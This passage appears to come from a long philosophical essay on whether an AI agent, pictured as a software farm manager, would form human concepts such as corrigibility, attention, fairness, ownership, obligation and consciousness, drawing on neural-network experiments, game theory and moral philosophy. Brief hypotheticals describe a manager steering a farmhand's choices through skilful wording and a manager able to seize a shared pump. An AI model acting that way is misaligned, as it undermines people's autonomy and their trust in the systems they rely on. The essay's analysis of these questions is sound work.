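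Even if the proposal works, the concept still depends on minds. A shelf is a predictable place for the eggs only if the other chefs would look there. A farm manager that recorded its actions in a file of four million lines would have made the information available, but not in a form the farmer could use. Another commenter suggests that an AI could put an internal price on everything its tasks use up or damage. Someone replies that damage to its reputation might be too hard to price, and reputation also depends on what people think. So Wentworth may be right to suspect that corrigibility doesn't depend on the AI's internals, but an AI would still need the concept *easy for a human to understand* in order to act corrigibly.

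### When control calls for a self-model

Some tasks seem to require an agent to represent part of itself. *Attention* is the process by which signals compete for a brain's limited computing resources. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls its attention better because it has a simplified model of that process. They call this model an *attention schema*, after the *body schema*, the model of the body that lets people sense roughly where their arms are when their eyes are closed. *Illusionism Big and Small* compares attention to a virtual limb that moves around and grasps objects. The theory is best known as an explanation of why people believe they are conscious, but its claim about control can be true even if that explanation is wrong.

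The claim draws on Conant and Ashby's idea that a good controller needs a model of what it controls. Their theorem proves much less than that, so the case for an attention schema has to rest on experiments.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained small neural networks to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The ball was a black pixel on a ten-by-ten grid, and at each step every other pixel had a 50% chance of being black. This noise disappeared only inside a *spotlight*, a three-by-three window that the network could move. To do well, the network had to keep the spotlight on the ball, which changed direction at an unpredictable point on its way down. A second grid, the attention schema, showed only the spotlight's position.

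After 150,000 games, networks with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the spotlight on the ball and 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. When the experimenters blanked the second grid after training, their performance fell sharply. Networks trained without the second grid scored only about 0.4 for tracking.

In principle, a network could do without the second grid, because the spotlight is visible in the first as a clear patch in the noise. But the spotlight has at most one black pixel, and so does a patch of pure noise with probability (1 + 9) / 2⁹, or about 2%. With dozens of such patches, a single frame is often ambiguous. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might have overcome this. They also gave the network a ready-made schema, so their experiment shows that a self-model can help, but not that an agent would form one.

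In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network would form an attention schema. They gave a similar network a second grid with a square that it could move independently of the spotlight. The network learned to use the square to keep track of the spotlight. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from the main grid alone, and 81% of the time when also given the square. Guessing would have succeeded 1.6% of the time.

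The network scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking and 1.73 out of 2 for catching. When Piefke and colleagues moved the square at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. The square didn't copy the spotlight's movements exactly, but a network with an exact copy did no better, so a rough self-model was enough. The self-model was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious, and moving the square at random did little harm.

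Piefke and colleagues made it easy for a schema to form, since the square was the same size as the spotlight and could make the same three moves. They also removed the memory that Wilterson and Graziano's networks had. The square was one of the few ways the network could carry information from one step to the next, so it may have been useful partly as a memory.

Evidence from people is less direct. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reviews an experiment by Tsushima and colleagues in which people looked for digits in a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. The dots were most distracting when 5% of them moved together, which was too few for people to tell the direction. At 20%, people could see the direction, and the dots no longer detectably affected their performance. The result fits the idea that people control their attention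 better when they are aware of what is attracting it. But stronger motion might produce both the awareness and the control, without either depending on a model of attention.

### Using a self-model to understand others

A model of one's own attention might also help with understanding someone else's. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained some networks to predict their own attention while they classified images. Other networks then had to distinguish real records of a network's attention from scrambled ones:

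| | Observed network has a schema | Observed network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Observer has a schema | 81% correct | 55% correct |
| Observer has no schema | 71% correct | 53% correct |

Guessing would give 50%, so the schema's main effect was to make a network easier for others to read. In a cooperative game, pairs of networks coloured in a picture and scored less if they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both had a schema averaged 2.04 points, and pairs without one averaged 1.76. A schema did not detectably change how well the networks classified images.

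However, the networks with a schema also set some of their attention scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step. The zeros may make these records easier to tell from scrambled ones, whether or not the network can predict itself. The observers were also built much like the networks they observed, so the results don't show that a self-model helps an agent understand a different kind of mind. For example, a farm manager that could predict its own attention perfectly might learn nothing from this about what distracts a cow.

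Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, report that a schema helped a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn faster and classify images more accurately. Their schema is a module that compresses the transformer's attention scores into a limited set of codes, reconstructs the scores from the codes and adds them to the originals. But the module changes the attention scores directly, so the improvement may come from the compression and not from anything the network represents about itself.

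These experiments give some support to the idea that competence can favour a self-referential category. The support is strongest for an agent that has to steer a narrow focus of attention and can't easily tell where that focus is. But such an agent needs a model of its own attention, which may be nothing like a person's model. The ball-catching networks needed the position of a square, and had no use for the concepts *bored* or *interrupted*. Two agents could both need self-models that share no concepts, as Yudkowsky's view would lead us to expect.

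### Pain, autonomy and respect

One contributor to the 2024 discussion called human values reflective because people care about states such as happiness and pain, and usually want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wanted to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would need to consider itself just as one more thing that might be blue.

Whether a cow is in pain depends on the cow's mind, not the farmer's. If the farmer took a painkiller, the cow would hurt as much as before. So *pain* isn't strictly reflective when one creature applies it to another. But people learn the concept partly from their own pain, and when they consider an unfamiliar animal, such as an octopus, they may ask whether its state is like theirs. An agent that had never been in pain would have to start from something else, such as injury, avoidance and learning.

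Thorat and Chopra say that a theory of consciousness must explain, among other things, how hurting differs from merely detecting harm. Without such an explanation, an outsider might base its concept of pain on detecting damage, and would then count a reflex in an anaesthetised cow as pain.

*Autonomy* depends on more than the number of options a person has. A farmhand who can choose among eight rotas has log₂ 8, or 3, bits of choice, and the manager can calculate this without knowing anything about itself. But if the manager words its messages so skilfully that she always picks the rota it prefers, she has much less autonomy, even though she still has eight options.

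The key question is whether the decision was really the farmhand's own. People judge this partly from their experience of making decisions, which teaches them to tell a good argument from pressure that wears them down. An AI whose developers can edit its goals directly may have no similar distinction in its own case. It would have to learn the human distinction from outside, as with *easy for a human to understand*. Wanting control over its own future also wouldn't, by itself, give an AI a reason to want the farmhand to have control over hers.

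*Respect* depends on minds in several ways. Whether it is respectful to interrupt an older colleague in a village depends on how people there would take it, which an outsider can study. Treating someone without respect can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. If a farm manager never asks a farmhand for her opinion, she may stop forming opinions about the work, and the manager will then conclude from the farm's records that there was no point in asking.

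But respect is also an attitude. Two managers could send the farmhand the same courteous messages, one because it gives weight to her views and the other because courtesy reduces staff turnover. To tell whether it respects her, a manager would need an accurate model of its own reasons. The attention experiments don't suggest that control requires a model this accurate. Piefke and colleagues' network did as well with rough hints about its spotlight as with an exact copy. A manager could therefore know enough about itself to run the farm and still be wrong about whether it respects the people who work there.

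## Fairness, obligation and other abstract concepts

Fairness, marriage and obligation are abstract, since no camera or collar can detect them directly. An abstract concept needn't be arbitrary, and it needn't be reflective, that is, dependent on the mind that uses it, as *easy to understand* is. *Four* is abstract, for example, but a pen that holds four cows holds four whether a farmer or a machine counts them.

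How easily an outsider could acquire an abstract concept depends on what fixes its boundary:

- *Structure* fixes concepts like *four*, *equal division* and *reciprocity*. They apply wherever things stand in a certain pattern, whatever the things are.
- *Convention* fixes *marriage* and *ownership*, which apply because people follow certain rules.
- *Practical role*, the part a concept plays in deciding what to do, seems to be what makes something a concept of *good* or *ought*.

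Some words, such as "fair", involve a pattern, a convention and a recommendation. An equal split is a pattern, but whether anyone had a prior claim to what is being split depends on convention, and people who call the result fair are usually recommending it.

### Problems that any two agents share

Suppose two neighbouring farms, each with a software manager, share a pump. Each week a manager can pay for its share of the maintenance or skimp. If both pay, each gains 2, and if both skimp, each gains 1. If only one skimps, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, uses these payoffs to explain the *prisoner's dilemma*. A manager gains more by skimping, or *defecting*, whatever the other does, yet both gain more if both pay, or *cooperate*, than if both defect. The payoffs would be the same for two countries or two alien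 species, so any of them could find the concept of defection useful.

When the same agents meet repeatedly, an agent can do well by cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, a strategy game theorists call *tit-for-tat*. To follow it, the agent has to track whether the other defected. O'Connor points out that a single mistake can then start a long cycle of retaliation between two agents that would both prefer to cooperate. An apology can end the cycle, but only if it requires a sacrifice or is hard to fake.

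The pump example shows how cost can separate sincere apologies from insincere ones. A manager gains 1 a week when its neighbour no longer trusts it and 2 a week when they cooperate. If an apology restores cooperation for 20 weeks, the manager gains an extra 20 × (2 − 1) = 20. If the manager instead defects as soon as it is trusted again, it gains 3 for one week, an extra 3 − 1 = 2, and then loses its neighbour's trust. An apology that costs more than 2 and less than 20 is therefore worth making only for a manager that intends to keep cooperating. O'Connor suggests that guilt evolved partly because it leads people to accept such costs. A software manager could use the category *sincere apology* in the same way without feeling guilty.

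This argument depends on agents needing each other. A manager that could seize the pump and was sure it would never want anything else from its neighbour would have much less reason to track who had defected.

### Ten hours of water

In a dry week the pump can run for only ten hours. Each manager asks for a number of hours without knowing what the other will ask for. If the requests add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they quarrel and get nothing. O'Connor discusses a version in which the only possible requests are 3, 5 and 7. One manager's hours are then:

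| | Other asks for 3 | Other asks for 5 | Other asks for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask for 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask for 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Three pairs of requests are stable, meaning that neither manager could do better by changing only its own request: 5 and 5, 3 and 7, and 7 and 3. Rationality alone doesn't select one of them. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999) goes further, explaining that in a similar game two players could make any combination of demands even if they are rational and both know it. Each might ask for 7, mistakenly believing that the other will ask for 3.

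But 5 and 5 is the only split that stays the same when the managers swap places. If nothing distinguishes the managers, neither has any reason to expect to be the one that gets 7. An agent that notices this has a use for the concept of an equal split, whatever it thinks of fairness.

Evolution can also lead to equal splits, though not reliably. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms imagines two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has a special claim, and asks which demands would spread through a population if successful ones became more common. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, populations with random starting points end up dividing equally about 62% of the time in such models, and do so more reliably when agents deal mostly with their neighbours.

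The rest can get stuck in a wasteful mixture of modest and greedy managers. In the water game, suppose 3/7 of the managers always ask for 3 hours and 4/7 always ask for 7. The greedy ones average 7 × 3/7 = 3 hours, the same as the modest ones, although everyone could have 5. A newcomer that asked for 5 would average only 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1, so its strategy wouldn't spread. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, Alexander says that accounts like Skyrms's use the robustness of principles of justice to explain why people follow them. Equal division, with a 62% success rate, isn't very robust, and an agent in the wasteful population would do better to track who is greedy than whether a split is equal.

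A dislike of inequality can spread too. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, gives some agents the utility function

u = own share − α × |own share − other's share|.

With α = 0.25, getting 3 hours while the other gets 7 is worth 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. That is better than nothing, so an agent like this would accept a greedy agent's split if it would otherwise get nothing. In Torsell's model, agents play a similar game repeatedly and learn from experience, and those that dislike inequality eventually replace the selfish ones under a broad range of conditions. This result depends on the agents' learning. It also concerns material success, so it gives a selfish agent no reason to care about equality for its own sake.

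### Does "fair" mean equal division?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), three people find a pie in a forest, and one of them, Zaire, wants more than a third. Yudkowsky holds that an equal split is simply what "fair" means here. A commenter on *Against asking if AIs are conscious* defends this position, arguing that if one person thinks it fair to split a pie evenly and another thinks it fair to have the whole pie, the first is right and the second is wrong. On this view, the second person is talking about something other than fairness, rather than offering a rival theory of it. The commenter compares fairness to mathematical truth and finds similar symmetries elsewhere in morality, as when people generalize from "A mustn't murder B" and "B mustn't murder A" to "nobody may murder anybody".

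The essay replies that such features are useful in mental machinery that evolved for cooperation, but that their usefulness isn't evidence of an underlying moral reality. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the claim about meaning. If we invented the word "blick" for equal splits, it would be an objective fact that some splits are blick. Zaire could accept that his split isn't blick and still ask why he should care. An alien could therefore share the concept of an equal split, and agree with us about which splits are equal, without recognising any obligation to split things that way.

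It is also unclear what has to be equal. One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue asks what would be fair if all three people had been poisoned and the only antidote was a whole pie. Another suggests that Zaire split himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and merge again with half the pie. The suggestion is a joke, but a software manager could easily copy itself, so agents must agree on who counts as one party before they can divide anything equally.

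Dividing by benefit is also a problem because there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. We could double all the numbers that represent one agent's preferences without changing what it prefers, but an outcome worth 12 to each agent would then be worth 24 to one and 12 to the other.

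Even when everyone agrees on who is sharing what, mathematicians have several definitions of a fair division. It is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer someone else's share, *equitable* if everyone values their own share equally, and *efficient* if no other division would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Two people can always divide a cake in a way that meets all three conditions. With more people, this is sometimes impossible. Mathematics can't determine which condition they should then give up (Quanta Magazine, 2016).

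Agents may not need to agree on one definition of fairness. Yudkowsky considers two agents that play a prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. If the other agent insists on a deal that gives you 9 and itself 14, he thinks you should refuse, because otherwise everyone will offer you that deal. But if the other agent honestly thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, Yudkowsky would accept a deal that gives you 10 and the other agent 11. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its claims.

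Two bargaining agents both lose something by disagreeing, so there is some pressure towards a common standard of fairness. But each can do fairly well with its own idea of fairness if it also keeps track of what the other considers fair. The need to bargain therefore favours a family of related concepts over any particular one.

### Marriage and ownership

Equal shares make sense when nobody has a better claim than anyone else. If a will leaves two thirds of a field to one heir, most people would think it unfair to divide the field in half. *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) treats equal division as the special case in which ownership shares are equal. The heirs' shares depend on the will, so no one could discover them by inspecting the field.

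Ownership and marriage exist only because people act as if they do. The philosopher John Searle gave the general form of such facts as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, signing a register counts as getting married in a country where officials, courts and banks treat it that way. If everyone permanently forgot the practice, no marriages would remain, although the couples' bodies would be the same.

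Conventions can still have good reasons behind them. Suppose two agents want the same trough, which is worth 4 to each, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. If they always fight and each wins half the time, each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If whoever arrives first always keeps the trough, and each is first half the time, each averages 2, so both have a reason to want some rule about possession. In this simple model, though, a rule that the latecomer always gets the trough would work just as well.

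Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, found respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies they studied, but who could own what varied considerably. Depending on the society, owners might be men, women, children or chiefs, and they might own land, movable goods or other people. An agent could work out from game theory that a village probably has rules about property without knowing who owns a particular cow.

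An agent needs to know whether a farmer is married only if the village's marriage practices affect something the agent is trying to predict or control. A distinction that makes no difference to any future observation is useless for prediction. A machine that mixes feed can ignore marriage. A machine that manages the farm on the farmer's orders may need to know whether he is married, because that could determine who inherits the farm and gives the orders after he dies. If the law and the local church disagree about the marriage, the machine might need one variable for inheritance and another for who gets invited to dinner.

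People don't necessarily think that convention also determines whether it is wrong to break the rules. O'Connor describes a study in which Amish schoolchildren agreed that working on Sunday would be all right if God said so, but most didn't agree that stealing would be. These children seemed to think that something other than convention makes stealing wrong, even though convention may determine who owns what.

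### Moral Twin Earth and other oughts

Any agent that plans needs a way to choose an action. If an AI farm manager scores its options and carries out the highest-scoring one, the score plays part of the role that *ought* plays for people. But people also use "ought" to criticise each other, and they can believe they ought to do something and then not do it. Even a machine that used a concept in all these ways might apply it to very different acts than people do.

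In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth in their objection to Boyd. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's story about a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O, though the inhabitants call it "water". Most people conclude that the word means something different there, so a visitor who says "water is H₂O" and a local who says "water isn't H₂O" don't disagree.

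Suppose that our use of "right" has been shaped by which acts have the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it has been shaped by which acts fulfil certain duties. A farmer has promised to lend her neighbour a tractor, but she could do slightly more good by lending it to somebody else. We say that breaking the promise is right, and they say it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", both statements could be true and we wouldn't be disagreeing. Since most people feel that we would be, Horgan and Timmons concluded that the property that shapes a community's use of "right" doesn't determine what the word means.

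Janice Dowell replied in 2016 that these intuitions aren't good evidence. We are competent speakers of our own language, but she sees no reason to trust our judgments about what words mean in a language that nobody speaks. Her objection limits what we can conclude about meaning from the story. It doesn't affect the most important possibility for this report, that two agents could guide their actions with concepts that play the same role but pick out different acts.

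A community might have a word, "ought*", that plays exactly the same role as our "ought" but applies to different acts. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund calls concepts like the one this word expresses *alternative normative concepts*. We might say they ought to keep fewer promises, and they might answer that we ought* to keep more. Both statements could be true. If we ask which concept we *ought* to use, we are already using ours, and they could ask the same question with "ought*" and get a different answer. This is a problem for anyone who thinks reality itself favours one way of acting.

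One solution Eklund explores is that a concept's role determines what it refers to, so two concepts with the same role can't apply to different acts. A manager whose action-guiding concept played the full role of *ought* would then be mistaken if it applied the concept to whatever produces the most milk. But this mistake need not ever reduce the amount of milk produced, so the manager's training might never correct it.

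A researcher looking for the concept of *ought* inside a machine could search for the variable that determines the machine's choices, or for the one that best matches human judgments about what people ought to do. These may be different variables. For example, the first might track milk revenue, while the second might only help the machine predict complaints.

### How far people agree

If human societies differ greatly in what they consider good, an outsider has no single set of human moral categories to learn. Curry and colleagues tested this with written accounts of 60 societies from around the world. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour, each of which solves some problem of cooperation. Curry and Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and social norms, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 that they had marked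 as relevant. The coders then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus:

| Behaviour | Approving paragraphs | Societies (of 60) | Initial agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 0.56 |
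| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 0.14 |

An agreement score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

The method partly explains the near-unanimity. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and both phrases are already favourable. The study also didn't measure how societies rank the seven values when they conflict. In a published comment, the philosopher David Wong gives the example of a man who steals a sheep. Confucius thought the man's son shouldn't report him, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right over his father. An agent that knew only that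 both thinkers valued family and property couldn't predict which of them would favour reporting the theft.

Fairness has the least evidence of the seven, although it has one of the clearest arguments from game theory. Curry and colleagues attribute this partly to their strict coding, which excluded praise for sharing in general. The Kapauku of New Guinea, one of the societies that met their standard, call their idea of justice "half-half". People within a single society also disagree about fairness. The commentators Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings three to one, while the other preferred an equal split.

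The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that much of morality has little to do with cooperation, including rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues reply that many sexual rules may solve problems of cooperation. The objection matters for the argument from shared problems because, if Bloom is right, an outsider that learned about morality only by bargaining with people would miss a lot of it. For example, none of the seven behaviours covers kindness to cows, which have nothing to bargain with.

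Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 common meanings across 41 languages. They used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. To compare "beautiful" with its French translation, for example, they checked whether the words closest to it in English had translations close to it in French. Meanings matched best in highly structured domains such as number, quantity and kinship, and much less well for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts. They also matched better between languages that were historically related, or whose speakers lived close together or had similar cultures.

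This is good evidence that abstract concepts aren't always the least shared. It also counts against a simple version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which words for animals and plants should match best because they name clusters that exist in nature. However, the method measures how people write about things, which may vary more than the categories themselves. People in two countries can agree on which animals are cows and still write about them differently if one country eats cows and the other considers them sacred. Number words may match so well partly because they appear in similar lists everywhere.

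The study used basic vocabulary, so it provides little evidence about moral words. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that "fair" has no exact equivalent in other European languages, and German speakers borrowed the English word. They could presumably divide a pie equally before borrowing the word, but they may not have grouped equal shares, honest play and reasonable prices under one concept.

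## Consciousness, suffering and moral patients

An AI farm manager that had never felt anything would have to learn about pain secondhand, and it may never need a category for feeling. Philosophers call this kind of feeling *phenomenal consciousness*. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, which most people think is true of a cow but not of a milk meter.

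A cow is in *functional distress* if she is in a state that makes her avoid whatever causes it, learn from it, and give up other things, such as food, to end it. She has *felt suffering* if she is having an unpleasant experience. She is a *moral patient* if her interests matter morally for her own sake. An injured cow probably meets all three definitions, but an insect or a machine may meet only some of them.

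### Whether feeling makes a difference

*Epiphenomenalists* believe that activity in a cow's brain causes both her kick and her pain, and that the pain itself causes nothing. Let F be everything physical about the cow, C whether she feels pain, and B anything the agent will later observe. Then

P(B | F, C) = P(B | F).

On this view, an agent never needs to know about the pain, because the physical facts already support the best possible forecast. What people say about pain also has a purely physical explanation, so an agent could predict all of the farmer's complaints about his back without a variable for how he feels.

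The agent might still track pain by accident. If the laws of nature produce pain whenever certain nerves fire together, a variable for that firing would rise and fall with the pain. But the agent would have no reason to distinguish levels of firing that produce pain from levels that don't.

Suppose instead that pain is a physical or functional property that does affect behaviour. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought it obvious that consciousness has effects, since without it we would be blind and bump into things. Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, is more interested in whether an unconscious creature could have some other internal state with the same effects. An agent that predicts how cows behave has a reason to represent whatever state has these effects in cows, but whether that state is also a feeling makes no difference to the agent's forecasts.

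A property can also have effects that a particular agent never detects. Suppose a vet operates on a cow using one drug that paralyses her and another that stops her forming memories, but no anaesthetic. She may be in agony, and a brain scanner might reveal it. But if the manager's sensors are off during the operation and the pain leaves no trace in later readings, the manager will make the same forecasts for her as for an anaesthetised cow. A minimal predictor would drop the distinction between the two cows, as it would with the bought and stolen heifers.

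### Many boundaries near the human one

An agent that needs a variable close to felt pain may still draw its boundary in a different place than humans do. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) points out that the brain processes people call conscious have many properties at once. His example is *global workspace theory*, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as memory and planning. In human adults, the broadcast information also depends on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and is available for speech. A cow has a cortex but can't speak, an octopus has neither, and a robot might have the broadcast and speech without a cortex. Kammerer thinks there is often no fact about whether such processes are similar enough to ours to be conscious.

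Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations. Suppose everyone agrees that a mind with all three is conscious and a mind with none isn't. Each of the other six combinations could count as conscious or not, so there are 2⁶, or 64, possible boundaries. Even if gaining one of these properties never makes a mind stop being conscious, 18 boundaries remain. All 18 classify a mind with all three properties as conscious, so an agent whose only examples were ordinary adults, who have all three, couldn't tell which boundary people meant, or whether they meant any in particular.

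### Lee's case for a family of properties

Lee argues that no boundary of this kind is likely to be special if *reductive materialism* is true. Reductive materialists hold that consciousness is a complex property that we could in principle define in non-mental terms. According to Lee, this supports *deflationary pluralism*, the view that consciousness is one of a family of similar properties that are about equally significant. His argument runs roughly as follows:

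1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. People can't discover its complex nature by looking inward.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, and perhaps on the physical facts around it.
4. So someone who understood consciousness from outside could judge its significance better than someone who merely had it.
5. From outside, several similar properties seem as significant as consciousness.
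6. So if reductive materialism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism.

To support step 5, Lee imagines a superintelligent alien scientist who isn't conscious, never looks inward and knows exactly how human brains work. The scientist can describe brains abstractly, which covers more creatures, or in detail, which explains more about each one. Lee doubts that there is a correct way to weigh these advantages, so he doubts that the level of description at which consciousness is found would stand out to the scientist.

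He expects the same result when the scientist compares species. Suppose human consciousness requires nerve cells that fire together 40 times a second and so combine information from different parts of the brain. A creature without nerve cells might combine information just as well by other means. Even if this creature isn't conscious, its internal state could explain as much about its behaviour as consciousness explains about ours. We might then learn nothing important about the creature by finding out that it isn't conscious.

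Small differences in the boundary raise the same issue. Lee supposes that lobsters just barely count as conscious, and imagines people whose word "conscious" covers almost the same creatures as ours but leaves out lobsters. Both groups say it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if lobsters feel conscious pain, but only our rule forbids it. Intuitively, these people seem to have missed something. A deflationary pluralist can reply that their category is as good as ours.

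The philosopher John Hawthorne objects that reasoning like Lee's would also undermine the significance of truth. We could define *true\** so that it applied to almost the same statements as *true*. An outsider might see nothing special about either definition, but a man who thinks his hair is on fire cares whether that is true, not whether it is true\*. Lee answers that it is hard to see how a view from inside could provide this kind of insight. He could also reply that an agent relying on true\* would sometimes fail to put out a real fire, which an outsider could observe, whereas an agent with a slightly different concept of consciousness might never fail at any of its tasks.

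Lee defends deflationary pluralism only as a claim about which distinctions are significant in nature, and leaves the moral version aside. But he thinks people normally consider felt pain worse than an unfelt counterpart because they assume the two are very different in nature. If that assumption is wrong, they need another reason to consider felt pain worse.

### The conviction that the line is deep

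Many philosophers find Lee's conclusion hard to believe. In a passage Lee quotes, Galen Strawson (1994) calls the line between beings that have experiences and those that don't arguably "the most important theoretical line to be drawn in the whole of reality". He admits that it may look unimportant to biologists who study behaviour without considering experience. Derek Parfit (1995) imagined an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles after an injury. He thought that even if we knew everything about its behaviour and nervous system, there would still be a real difference between its being in great pain and its being unconscious.

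Their conviction could be correct even if an agent had no use for the category. If consciousness is a basic feature of the world, as electric charge is, it is highly natural in Lewis's sense. But if it also has no effects, an agent without the concept would predict just as well, so it wouldn't be natural *to* any agent. Parfit's view is harder to combine with reductive materialism. Lee points out that if reductive materialism is true, consciousness presumably depends on physical quantities that vary continuously, and any sharp boundary would be rather arbitrary.

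In "Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage" (2016), Eric Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by example, without choosing a theory of it. Seeing a colour, feeling a pain and imagining a tune are conscious, while growing fingernails and absorbing fat from food are not. Consciousness is the most obvious property that the conscious examples share and the others lack, and he thinks there is only one obvious candidate.

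Schwitzgebel's examples may well work for human readers, but Goodman used emeralds to show that the same examples fit many categories, and which one is obvious depends on the learner. An agent without feelings might conclude from Schwitzgebel's examples that they concern *events a person can report*. That category would fit most of the examples but would exclude a newborn calf.

### A concept people made for each other

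In *Against asking if AIs are conscious*, AlexMennen argues that the question of whether AIs are conscious isn't coherent. People developed the concept of consciousness to understand one another. Each of us knows something about our own thinking, and other people's minds work similarly, so "like me, with some differences" is a useful first guess about another person. The guess is less reliable for a bat, even though bats share much of our evolutionary history, and AlexMennen thinks it is nearly useless for a language model.

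AlexMennen imagines a civilisation of people with legs but no arms, who have one word that we could translate as either "leg" or "limb". When they meet humans, they wonder whether arms count. Their past use of the word doesn't determine the answer.

A single scale from unconscious to fully conscious wouldn't solve the problem. AlexMennen suggests that our superintelligent descendants might have a concept similar to consciousness and consider us a borderline case of it, while we would consider both them and ourselves fully conscious.

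Schwitzgebel also argues in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026) that although a person's experiences at any moment seem to belong to a single whole, this unity may be peculiar to creatures like us. If one AI farm manager ran in 40 barns at once with a partly shared memory, it might be unclear whether to count one mind or 40. The number could matter a great deal because, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes, the ethical stakes depend on how many subjects a system contains as well as on whether it is conscious.

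One critic replies that people who ask whether a machine is conscious want to know whether it has any subjective experience, of whatever kind. AlexMennen answers that experience might belong to a cluster of related phenomena, some of which never occur in people. What we have said about our own experience might not determine whether the others count as experience too. This is a good reason to think the question may have no answer. But the limb example suggests how we might find one. The people without arms could study how arms grow, discover that arms and legs develop in much the same way, and decide for good reason that both are limbs.

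A category can also have imprecise edges and still be exactly what people care about. In an online debate about animal minds, one participant compared consciousness to a piston steam engine. In the comparison, a woman has been obsessed with piston steam engines all her life but has no idea how they work. She might suspect that every machine, or even every rock, is one to some small degree. If she learned how the engine worked, she would find that there are many ways to build one and some doubtful cases, but also that it needs particular parts to run. Piston steam engines would still be special to her because of what she values, not because of anything in physics.

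Another participant asked what she values when she points at an engine. She might value piston steam engines, all engines, or machines in general, with more concern for those most like that one. Suppose consciousness has five parts and a fish has each of them to half the human degree. If our concern follows the average of the parts, the fish gets 0.5. If it follows their product, because each part is useless without the others, the fish gets 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. An agent that knew everything about fish brains would still need to know what people value to choose between these formulas.

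### Looking for a natural kind

Scientists may be able to find the boundary of consciousness without a definition. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea compare the problem to the study of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed it from signs such as jaundice and fever. Investigators looked for patterns in how these signs occurred together and eventually found viruses that explained the patterns. Tests for the viruses can now correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

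Bayne and Shea propose studying consciousness in the same way. Researchers would start with abilities that seem to go with consciousness, such as describing what one sees, controlling one's actions, and learning that one stimulus predicts another. If these abilities tend to occur together, researchers would look for what explains this. The explanation might be a way of processing information, which a machine could share, or something specific to nerve cells. The paralysed cow could then be a clear case of consciousness even though she shows none of the usual signs.

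An agent without feelings could also follow this method, treating consciousness as a hidden variable, like infection. This is probably the best reason to expect such an agent to find a category close to ours, but it depends on consciousness being a single underlying kind, which Bayne and Shea consider an open question. They also allow for borderline cases. Hepatitis turned out to have several viral causes, which an agent needs to tell apart when choosing a treatment, and consciousness might likewise turn out to be several kinds.

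Some neuroscientists want to replace the concept of consciousness with more measurable properties, such as whether information is available throughout the brain and whether the brain monitors its own processing. Bayne and Shea object that this may mean studying something other than consciousness. But an agent that only wants to predict behaviour has no earlier concept to preserve, so it would use whichever properties predicted behaviour best.

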